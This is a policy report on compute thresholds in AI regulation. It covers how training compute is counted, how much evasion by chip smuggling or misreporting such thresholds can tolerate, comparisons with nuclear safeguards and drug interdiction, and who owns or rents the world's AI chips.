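# Compute thresholds in AI regulation and how much evasion they can tolerate

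## What compute thresholds are and what counts as evading them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies to an artificial intelligence (AI) model or to the people who build it. Lawmakers use these thresholds to identify the few very powerful models among the thousands that exist, preferably before they are finished. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, traces the first one to an executive order that US President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the European Union had included a threshold in its AI Act. Researchers have since proposed thresholds for stricter rules, up to a worldwide ban on large training runs.

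Any rule of this sort creates an incentive to cheat. Supporters of compute thresholds often reply that serious cheating would require thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and that smaller-scale cheating does little damage. Whether they are right depends largely on how much computation a dangerous model takes and how many chips that requires.

### Training compute and how to count it

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly as the model processes data, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication.

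FLOP is easy to misread because chip makers use almost the same abbreviation for speed. Pistillo and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's performance would then be the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the A100, an older Nvidia AI chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. A week at that speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

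There are two common ways to estimate the total compute used to train a model. One is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This method is fairly accurate, but it needs figures that only the developer has.

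The other method starts from the hardware, and it matters more for questions of evasion, since an outsider may be able to learn how many chips someone owns:

compute = number of chips × effective operations per second per chip × seconds

The word "effective" is there because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed. The guide works through the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 2,500 chip-days on an earlier Nvidia chip. At a peak of 125 trillion operations per second per chip and 30 per cent utilisation, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Half as many chips running for twice as long would reach the same total.

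### From operations to chips

Analysts commonly count different AI chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the computing power of one NVIDIA H100. NVIDIA (2024) lists the chip's speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that saves time and memory. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications. Without sparsity, according to a footnote in the data sheet, the speed is half as high. At 50 per cent utilisation, the chip then performs about 10^15 effective operations per second, the figure this report uses for one H100 from here on.

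Over 100 days, one such chip performs 8.64 × 10^21 FLOP. The chips needed for a 100-day run follow by division:

| Training compute | H100s, 8-bit arithmetic | H100s, 16-bit arithmetic | A known model of that order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 116 | about 230 | DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24) |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,160 | about 2,300 | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 11,600 | about 23,000 | Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26) |
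| 10^27 FLOP | 116,000 | about 230,000 | none publicly known |

The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates by Epoch AI, which lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The DeepSeek figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues that contains the full text of a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of AI that far exceeds human ability.

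The table includes a 16-bit column because developers have long trained in that more precise format. An H100 processes 16-bit numbers at half the speed of 8-bit ones, so the same number of operations takes twice as many chips. Lower utilisation raises the number further. At 16 bits and 30 per cent utilisation, a 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,900 H100s. Scher and colleagues also assume 8-bit training at 50 per cent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Optimistic assumptions are the cautious choice here because they make it less likely that the estimate overstates how many chips an evader would need.

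Anyone drafting a rule also has to decide whether an 8-bit operation should count as much as a 16-bit one. Epoch AI does not adjust for number format. The draft treaty uses the higher of the raw count and its 16-bit equivalent, so a developer cannot reduce the official total by changing format.

None of these quantities is large for the biggest companies. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100e. Using the conversion above, that site could perform 10^26 FLOP in under 19 hours. The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

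### Why compute tracks ability, and how loosely

Regulators use training compute as a stand-in for danger because a developer can calculate it before a model exists, when nobody can measure the danger directly. Heim and Koessler connect compute to risk in three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss (its error in predicting data), a relationship researchers have charted closely enough to speak of scaling laws. Lower loss tends to make the model more capable. Greater capability tends to bring greater risk, because people can misuse the model for worse things and will rely on it more. Each step is only a tendency, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

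The link between training compute and capability is tightest when the methods stay the same. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share a training recipe. They compared each model's training compute with the length of the software tasks it could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Once they allowed each family its own starting level on each test, a single slope accounted for about 91 per cent of the remaining variation across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. Two families are a small sample, and the curve flattened somewhat at the top.

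Compute predicts performance much less well when developers use different methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Ten times the compute roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, enough to raise a model's score from 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. But compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation across all the models. Even after allowing for the developer and the release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th.

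Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, among the best models of their time, to compute. That figure is more relevant to a rule aimed at the most powerful models, but it rests on breaking down the scores of only two of them, the top performers in the first and last periods. Even at the frontier, size alone doesn't guarantee better performance. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 received more pretraining data than any other model had, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

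So a compute threshold sorts models by capability only roughly. If the 41-fold spread is a fair guide, an efficient developer might get the same performance from 10^24 FLOP as an inefficient one gets from 4 × 10^25. Some of that spread probably reflects training aimed at particular tests, since it widens to 186-fold on a mathematics benchmark. Even so, it is large enough that whether a model falls just below or just above a threshold is weak evidence of how capable it is.

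### The kinds of rule

A trigger threshold allows developers to train models above the line but requires them to meet duties such as testing and reporting. The EU's AI Act sets this threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A training cap forbids training above the line, and Scher and colleagues propose a global cap of 10^24 FLOP. A cluster threshold requires owners of connected hardware above the line to register it, whatever its use. Biden's order contained a cluster threshold, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives as 10^20 operations per second combined with very fast networking. That is about 50,000 H100s at peak 8-bit speed.

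Controls on chip sales, such as the restrictions on exports to China that the United States introduced in October 2022, restrict chips by their individual performance and set no training threshold. As with training thresholds, their success depends on how much compute someone can gather despite them.

A cap on training compute needs to be backed up by a cluster threshold, which limits the size of unregistered clusters, because inspectors can find chips but cannot see computations that were run in the past. Scher and colleagues set the cluster threshold at 16 H100e, and a cluster of that size would take about two years to reach their training cap.

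Trigger thresholds and caps both apply to making a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) documents that no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to inference, which means running a finished model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The size of training runs therefore offers no reassurance once someone steals or publishes a finished model.

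### Evasion, avoidance, leakage and obsolescence

People use "evasion" loosely for any way a threshold can fail. The term covers four different things, and an argument based on quantity applies to only some of them.

Evasion in the strict sense means breaking the rule in secret. A government evades a training cap if it signs the treaty and then trains a forbidden model on undeclared chips. A company evades a trigger threshold if it tells European regulators that a run took 9 × 10^24 FLOP when it took twice that. Ansari observes that the American, European and British arrangements have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. A regulator would probably learn of a false report only from an employee or a cloud provider.

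Avoidance means staying within the letter of the rule while defeating its aim. Suppose a developer plans a run to finish at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, and makes up for the lost capability by letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. Better detection would not help, because the developer has nothing to hide. Changing the rule would, because its wording determines what counts as avoidance and what counts as evasion. For example, an owner who keeps 12 H100s in each of two buildings escapes a plain 16-chip registration rule. The same arrangement would violate the draft treaty, which forbids owners to split up clusters to escape registration.

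Leakage is the share of the world's AI compute that escapes a rule. Smuggling adds to it, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. A rule's leakage tolerance is the largest leakage at which it still serves its purpose. The same percentage of leakage allows larger training runs as the world stock grows. One per cent of a stock of 1 million H100e is 10,000, not quite enough for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP. If the stock grows to 20 million, one per cent is 200,000, enough for a run twenty times larger in the same time. Scher and colleagues therefore object to plans that would monitor only new chips, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their proportion.

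A fixed compute threshold can become obsolete in two opposite ways as technology changes. First, developers learn to train powerful models with less compute, so some of these models fall below the threshold. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about twice the compute of the current European threshold, while DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took less than a third of that threshold. Second, budgets grow, so the threshold covers more models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Heim and Koessler are right to call efficiency gains natural progress and distinguish them from circumvention, which involves intent. But efficiency gains can still leave dangerous models below the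 threshold.

### The argument and the purposes it has to serve

With these terms in place, the case for tolerating some evasion runs as follows:

1. Dangerous models need a great deal of training compute.
2. That much compute is hard to gather unseen.
3. Few actors can gather it at all.
4. Leaks too small to supply such a training run therefore do little harm.

People who want quite different policies agree that leading AI models need large numbers of chips. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds only as an initial filter, note that these models often take tens of thousands. Scher and colleagues, who want a ban, consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Barnett says a training threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and the models people can train below the threshold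 are not dangerous.

The argument could easily go wrong in two ways. First, "a great deal" covers a huge range, from 116 chips for a run at the proposed cap to 116,000 for a run at 10^27 FLOP, and 116,000 chips may well be hard to hide while 116 are easy. Second, the argument treats a hundred consignments of smuggled chips as harmless, which assumes that nobody can combine them, either in one building or by training a single model across several sites. The argument does not apply to avoidance or obsolescence, because neither requires anyone to gather chips in secret.

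How much harm counts as "little" depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to trigger duties, each missed model adds only a small loss. A regulator who misses one model in ten loses the test results for that model but still has results for the other nine. Pistillo and colleagues treat the threshold as a filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, and such a filter is still useful if it misses some.

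A government that wants to slow a rival can also accept partial success. Leaked chips shorten the delay, but a rival with a tenth of the compute it wanted will probably still be behind.

A ban can tolerate much less evasion. Barnett argues that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, other states may have no way to verify that every copy has been deleted, and the few chips needed to run it are far harder to police than the thousands needed to train it. A single completed training run could then defeat the ban permanently, even if inspectors monitored 99 per cent of the world's chips.

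## Why large quantities may be easier to control than small items

Cocaine smuggling is harmful even if each smuggler carries only a little. In 2023 the world produced 3,708 tons of cocaine and authorities seized 2,275 tons, according to UN figures on ReliefWeb, a humanitarian information service. These figures don't give a true interception rate, because seizures include diluted cocaine while the production estimate is for the pure drug. But even if authorities had intercepted 60 per cent, nearly 1,500 tons would have remained on the market, and 25 million people used cocaine that year.

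Smuggling one AI chip across a border does almost no harm, because one chip cannot train a dangerous model in any useful time. The harm comes only if someone gathers thousands of chips and uses them to train the same model. The case for tolerating some evasion depends on this difference from cocaine, where each smuggled gram does harm on its own.

### Two ways harm can grow

The harm from cocaine or handguns is roughly proportional to the number of units that escape control. The first unit matters about as much as the ten-thousandth, and it makes little difference how many people the units are spread among. A police force that stops another 1 per cent of the flow prevents about 1 per cent of the harm.

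For something that is dangerous only in bulk, the line stays near zero until one holder reaches the minimum useful quantity, and then it rises steeply. The horizontal axis also has to change to show the largest amount that any one holder controls, because the total that has escaped doesn't determine the danger. A hundred groups that each have a hundredth of the plutonium needed for a bomb can't build one unless they pool it.

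Like drugs and guns, a single pathogen sample or piece of malicious software can do harm alone, but for these it is too optimistic to assume that harm rises in proportion to the number that escape control. Anyone with a virus sample can grow more of it, and anyone with a file can copy it, so one escape may do nearly as much harm as a thousand.

A made-up example shows how far apart the two curves can be. Suppose the world has 10 million units of a controlled item and a small share escapes. If the units are handguns, assume that every thousand that escape lead to one death. If they are H100s, assume that the harm comes from a training run of 10^26 FLOP and that each chip performs the usual 10^15 effective operations per second.

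| Share that escapes | Units | Deaths, if handguns | Training time if one holder has every escaped chip | Training time if ten holders have a tenth each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 0.2% | 20,000 | 20 | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| 1% | 100,000 | 100 | 12 days | 116 days |

If a secret training run has to finish within a year, before somebody notices it or the model is out of date, it needs at least about 3,200 chips. A leak of 0.2 per cent would exceed that minimum if one buyer got all the chips, but would be harmless if ten rivals split them and refused to cooperate.

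The steep curve doesn't always help the enforcer. If the authorities cut the leak from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, they prevent 80 of the 100 gun deaths. If a single holder has all the leaked chips, the same cut only delays the finished model from two weeks to two months. As long as the leak exceeds the minimum needed to train the model, a control on chips can work quite well by ordinary standards and still fail to prevent the harm.

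### Five properties compared

The minimum useful quantity is only one of the properties that affect how easy an item is to control. The table compares seven items on five of these properties. The entries are rough, and those for drugs, guns, pathogens and software are included mainly for contrast.

| Item | Harm from one unit | Minimum useful quantity | Hiding that quantity | Producers | Can a holder copy it? |
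|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | Small | One dose | Easy | Many, all illegal | No |
| Handguns | Up to several deaths | One | Easy | Many firms and workshops | No |
| Pathogen samples | Possibly an epidemic | One live sample | Very easy | Nature and many laboratories | Yes, by growing it |
| Malicious software | Varies widely | One copy | Very easy | Anyone with the skill | Yes, almost free |
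| Weapon-usable nuclear material | No nuclear explosion | Kilograms | Moderate: compact but radioactive | A few states | No |
| AI chips used for training | Almost none | Hundreds to many thousands | Harder: needs megawatts of power | One firm makes most of them | No |
| A finished AI model | Possibly the full harm | One copy | Very easy | A few developers | Yes, almost free |

Illegal drugs illustrate how hard control is when the minimum quantity is tiny and the producers are numerous. *Actions Needed to Improve Maritime Interdictions* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that the Coast Guard missed its main drug interdiction target throughout fiscal years 2015 to 2024. Lack of money alone doesn't obviously explain this, since GAO puts the Coast Guard's spending on stopping drugs and migrants at sea at about $2.6 billion in 2024, though the service did move ships and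 aircraft from drugs to migrants after 2021. The market has also kept growing, with a record 331 million users of illegal drugs in 2024, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026).

AI chips are easier to control than drugs in nearly every respect. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. They also stress how few firms can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. By comparison, each dual-use good on the international nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

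Chipmaking may not stay this concentrated. Ansari estimates that the most useful monitoring hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread, which is about as long as the concentration may last.

### Nuclear material as the closest precedent

Governments have controlled nuclear material by quantity for more than half a century. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep the promise, mainly by tracking uranium and plutonium. It focuses on these materials because, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step towards a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. The materials are also rare and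 give off radiation, so inspectors can track them unusually well.

The system depends on a measure called the significant quantity. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of a state making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses during production. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is the amount containing 25 kg of that isotope. For less enriched uranium, which needs more processing, it is the amount containing 75 kg.

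Inspectors use material accounting to look for missing quantities. Each state declares how much material it has and where. Inspectors then count items, take measurements and compare the results with the state's records. At plants that handle powders and liquids, the measurements never match the records perfectly, and a state could hide a theft in the discrepancy. At each plant, inspectors aim to be able to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing during the accounting period.

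Inspectors also have to detect a theft before the material can be made into a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to make metal parts for a bomb from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months from spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. The shorter this conversion time, the more often inspectors need to visit.

Nuclear safeguards allow exemptions for small quantities, but cautiously. A state can ask the IAEA to exempt gram quantities of plutonium or enriched uranium inside measuring instruments, but safeguards apply again if the state wants to process or store that material alongside safeguarded material. The IAEA also has a term, protracted diversion, for a state's removal of many small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. Chip controls modelled on nuclear safeguards should likewise tolerate small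 leaks only if repeated leaks don't add up to a large number of chips.

According to Baker, the strongest version of the IAEA's nuclear inspection system has had no known major failure. The earlier version focused on facilities that states declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections, which persuaded governments to give inspectors wider powers. Accurate accounts of known material did not protect against undeclared material, and undeclared chips would pose the same problem.

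### Where chips are unlike uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to fissile material and argues that governments should track them in a similar way. The comparison is useful, but chips differ from fissile material in several ways, most of which make chips harder to control.

Chips have far more legitimate uses than weapon-usable plutonium, which is rare in civilian life. A single data centre can hold more than a million H100-equivalents, most of them doing ordinary commercial work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adds that training a model for public benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. An inspector who finds a thousand chips in use therefore has to learn what they are computing to identify a violation, whereas finding a kilogram of undeclared plutonium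 is enough to establish one.

Inspectors can ignore phones and laptops, which leaves far fewer chips to track than the total suggests. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. But they also note that chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at ports won't find them.

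The deepest difference is that a bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium however long its owner waits, while a training run can use half the usual number of chips and take twice as long. Sastry and colleagues suggest an explanation by comparing the chip to the centrifuge that enriches uranium rather than to the uranium. Even a small enrichment plant can produce enough material for a bomb if it runs for long enough. The nearest equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium is therefore a number of FLOP, and the number of chips needed to perform them depends on how long the evader is willing to wait. Nuclear inspectors can measure both the centrifuges and the enriched uranium, but computation leaves no material to measure, so AI inspectors have to rely on the machines and whatever records the machines keep.

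Physics also keeps the nuclear minimum fairly steady, whereas developers keep finding ways to train a model of given ability on fewer chips.

### A chip is a small item too

One H100 chip is about as easy to smuggle as many other valuable goods. It is small enough to mail, and *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests that owners could mail chips to inspectors. Someone who wants 10,000 chips can split them across many parcels, each of which can be as hard to catch as a parcel of drugs. Large quantities are easier for the authorities to control only because the chips eventually have to work together.

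Bulk does make the loss much easier to detect, provided that there is a register of who owns each chip. CNAS proposes one, along with random inspections in which owners have to produce the chips that the register lists under their names. The number of inspections needed to catch at least one missing chip is approximately

inspections = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

where S is the total stock, N is the number missing and p is the desired chance of detection. With 1 million chips, 10,000 of them missing and a 90 per cent chance of detection, the answer is 229. Each check has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a missing chip, and 229 checks in a row will all fail only about one time in ten. If only 100 chips are missing, the same confidence takes about 23,000 inspections. If one is missing, inspectors have to check 900,000.

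Shavit applies the same idea to training runs. In his proposal, each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model in its memory, and inspectors examine a random sample of chips for signs of a forbidden run. A larger run uses more chips or keeps them busy for longer, so a sample is more likely to catch it. Shavit calculates that, if an owner has 100,000 chips, a 90 per cent chance of detecting a forbidden run within 30 days requires about 24,300 inspections a year for a run the size of GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP), 771 for a run of about 10^25 FLOP and 60 for a run of about 10^26.

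His calculation also partly answers the worry that an evader could avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. Doing so improves the evader's odds by less than 5 per cent, because inspectors get more chances to sample each chip. For runs of 10^25 FLOP or more, he estimates that covering the whole world would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

These results hold only for chips on the register. Shavit acknowledges that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips without the necessary security features, and that governments may not be able to find them all. Because of these chips and ordinary gaming hardware, inspectors could reliably detect only runs above a certain size. Several owners could also contribute a few chips each to one run, so that no single audit looked suspicious. Shavit proposes sampling the world's chips as if they had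 one owner, which takes many more inspections.

CNAS reasons that a frontier laboratory needs thousands or tens of thousands of chips, so limiting smuggling into China to tens or hundreds a year would seriously hold back the country's AI developers. That is sensible for a single year, but chips remain usable for several, so a tolerance for smuggled chips has to apply to the running total, as the nuclear rules on protracted diversion do. Five hundred chips a year for three years makes 1,500, and if they are H100s in the hands of one buyer, they can complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 77 days.

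### A finished model is a file

The reasons chips are easier to control than drugs apply only before and during training. Training produces a set of parameters, usually called the model's weights. At one byte each, 100 billion parameters take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Weights are an especially clear example of a small item, because one copy can be enough to do harm, is easy to hide, and can be duplicated as often as its owner likes.

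Sastry and colleagues rate compute as highly detectable and quantifiable, and trained models as much less so. They see no real nuclear parallel to the release of weights. A bomb design still leaves its holder in need of plutonium, while model weights are the finished product and take few chips to run. Shavit expects that even ordinary consumer hardware could run them.

Someone who steals a model still needs compute to use it on a large scale. A gang with a few dozen chips can run a few copies, while a company with thousands of chips can serve millions of customers. Harms that depend on the number of copies running, such as mass fraud, grow roughly in proportion to the chips available. But some harms don't need many copies. If a model helps someone design a dangerous pathogen, the design can spread without the model.

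With a compute threshold, a regulator can therefore stop a dangerous model from being built or learn of it in advance, but has little control over the model afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly treat securing weights and controlling chips as separate tasks. The two can support each other. Heim and Koessler describe how developers above the EU's threshold must protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack. The rule thus uses training, which is hard to hide, to trigger security requirements for weights, which are easy to steal. These requirements don't stop a developer from publishing the weights on purpose.

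### A minimum that nobody knows exactly

A minimum quantity is useful to a regulator only if the regulator knows what it is and it doesn't change. This seems to me the most serious objection to the argument, because without that knowledge the flat part of the curve may not be real.

Suppose experts agree that building a catastrophic model takes some minimum number of chips, but think that number is equally likely to be anywhere from 1,000 to 11,000. Someone with 3,000 chips has a 20 per cent chance of having enough, and every further 1,000 chips adds ten percentage points. The actual harm still jumps at the minimum, but the expected harm rises in a straight line over this range, as it does for handguns. A regulator who doesn't know the minimum therefore can't treat any leak in that range as harmless.

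Even the minimum amount of material needed for a nuclear bomb is disputed. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that the IAEA's figures are not the smallest amounts a bomb can contain. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has argued for cutting the IAEA's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

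The uncertainty about AI is much greater. Nobody has established how much compute it takes to train a model that could cause a catastrophe, and developers differ widely in how much ability they get from the same amount. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that work done after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, so a model that seems too small to be dangerous when the run ends may become dangerous later. Sastry and colleagues also warn that some narrow models, such as specialised military ones, could be dangerous even if trained with little compute.

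Defenders of compute as a control point accept most of this. Heim and Koessler reply that an evader who uses less compute gets a weaker and usually less dangerous model. They expect better methods to lower the requirement only gradually, so regulators can revise the threshold and add direct tests of models' abilities. Sastry and colleagues recommend a review at least once a year. They see compute controls as a way to influence when dangerous abilities spread, and want society to use the time gained to build defences.

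This reply is convincing for a threshold that triggers testing, because the regulator can correct a misplaced threshold the following year. It is much weaker for a ban, because the regulator might not learn that the threshold was too high until someone had built a catastrophic model.

Regular revision is also difficult. The IAEA's figures for uranium date from its first glossary in 1980. Moore explains that halving the figure for plutonium would require the chronically underfunded agency to inspect about twice as often, so any change becomes a political fight among its member states. A threshold for AI would have the same problem. In Shavit's figures, lowering the size of the run that inspectors have to catch from about 10^26 FLOP to about 10^25 raises the number of inspections roughly thirteenfold.

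## How many actors can assemble enough compute

Suppose the ten companies with the most AI chips agree to stop large training runs. The agreement can fail if one of them cheats, or if an eleventh company that never signed trains a large model openly. Inspections help against cheating but not against the outsider, which has broken no promise and has to be persuaded, cut off from chips or stopped by force.

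The claim that few actors can gather enough compute bears on two questions that people often confuse: how many actors a rule must cover to work, and how many evaders it takes to defeat it. Both answers depend on who owns the chips and who else can use them.

### Who holds the world's AI compute

At the end of 2025 the world had about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about 5 million of these to Google, mostly TPUs, the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the total, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The figures are rough. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of 17.1 million, and in April 2026 Epoch AI removed from its count about a million H100e that it had included by mistake.

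The stock is certainly much larger now. Epoch AI reports that it tripled in 2025, and its November 2026 analysis puts growth over a more recent year at 2.6-fold. If that pace held throughout 2026, the total would reach about 50 million H100e by the end of the year. Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter added 2 million H100e, a tenth of the total stock nine months earlier.

Most of this hardware is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up there, and about 10 per cent in China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the European Union has less than 5 per cent and that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known major AI cluster.

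Estimates of China's share of the world's compute depend on whether they include smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Without these, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates 2.8 million H100 equivalents, or 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million. The estimate ranges from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, mainly because nobody outside the industry knows how much compute Chinese companies rent.

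### A short list of suppliers

An actor without chips can't easily make its own. Nvidia designed over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, by Stanford HAI's estimate, and Google and Amazon supplied much of the remainder. TSMC has about 90 per cent of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity, according to Epoch AI. It also controls nearly all of the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. A government equipping a project from scratch would have to buy from these companies or replace all of them.

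China is the only country that has made real progress in replacing them. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Yet ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese designers had already supplied about 900,000 H100e. On paper, that is enough for 78 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each, though it is unclear how closely the chips live up to their specifications. The concentration of the supply chain keeps small actors from making their own chips, but it doesn't keep China from training large models or make it easier to find chips already on the market.

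### Renting instead of owning

Ownership figures understate how many actors can assemble enough compute, because the largest chip owners rent out much of what they have. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. By the end of 2025, Anthropic was using the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100 chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. By Epoch AI's count, that is more than all Chinese companies owned combined.

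Renting also turns a large investment into a much smaller bill. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month. Their figures for an OpenAI site in Texas imply that 100 megawatts supports about 50,000 such chips, each worth around 2.5 H100s. The rent for one H100e is then about $1,600 a month, which allows a rough price for each size of run:

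| Training compute | H100s for 100 days | Rough rent | Such runs the 2025 stock could support at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 116 | $600,000 | 170,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,160 | $6 million | 17,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 11,600 | $60 million | 1,700 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 116,000 | $600 million | 170 |

These prices leave out staff, data and failed experiments, and are based on the same efficient 8-bit training as before. Real projects would cost several times as much. Even so, "few actors" is false at the bottom of the table, because thousands of companies and universities can spend $600,000, and so can a well-funded criminal group. Almost any government can find $60 million. Money alone narrows the field to large companies and determined states only at 10^27 FLOP.

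A lack of skill rules out more actors, since many organisations that could pay for 11,600 H100s wouldn't know how to train a leading model on them. But compute thresholds don't restrict skill, which spreads as people change jobs and publish their methods.

The amount of hardware that counts as exceptional also grows quickly. The 100-megawatt site in this calculation has about 125,000 H100e. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a site of that size as large but no longer big enough to train frontier models. It would have been the world's largest AI data centre in September 2024, when the largest had 100,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. The record has doubled every seven months since.

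### What cloud providers know about their customers

A cloud provider bills for chips by the hour, so it knows how many a customer used and for how long. With an assumption about utilisation, it can calculate the most training compute the customer could have used. It could therefore notice, without reading any of the customer's data, that the customer had passed 10^26 FLOP.

A cloud provider's billing records don't show whether a customer used the chips for training. Someone who runs a popular chatbot may rent as many chips as someone who trains a new model, and a company can divide the same chips among dozens of small experiments. If a customer rents from three providers, each sees only its own part. Finding the total requires collecting records from all three, and providers keep even summary figures private. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute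 served firms based in China, and none would answer.

Providers can also check who the customer is. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, in effect required many data centres abroad to make such checks. The aim, according to BIS (2026), is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip exports. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that gives a company from China or another arms-embargoed country access to compute above a threshold equivalent to about 760 H100s.

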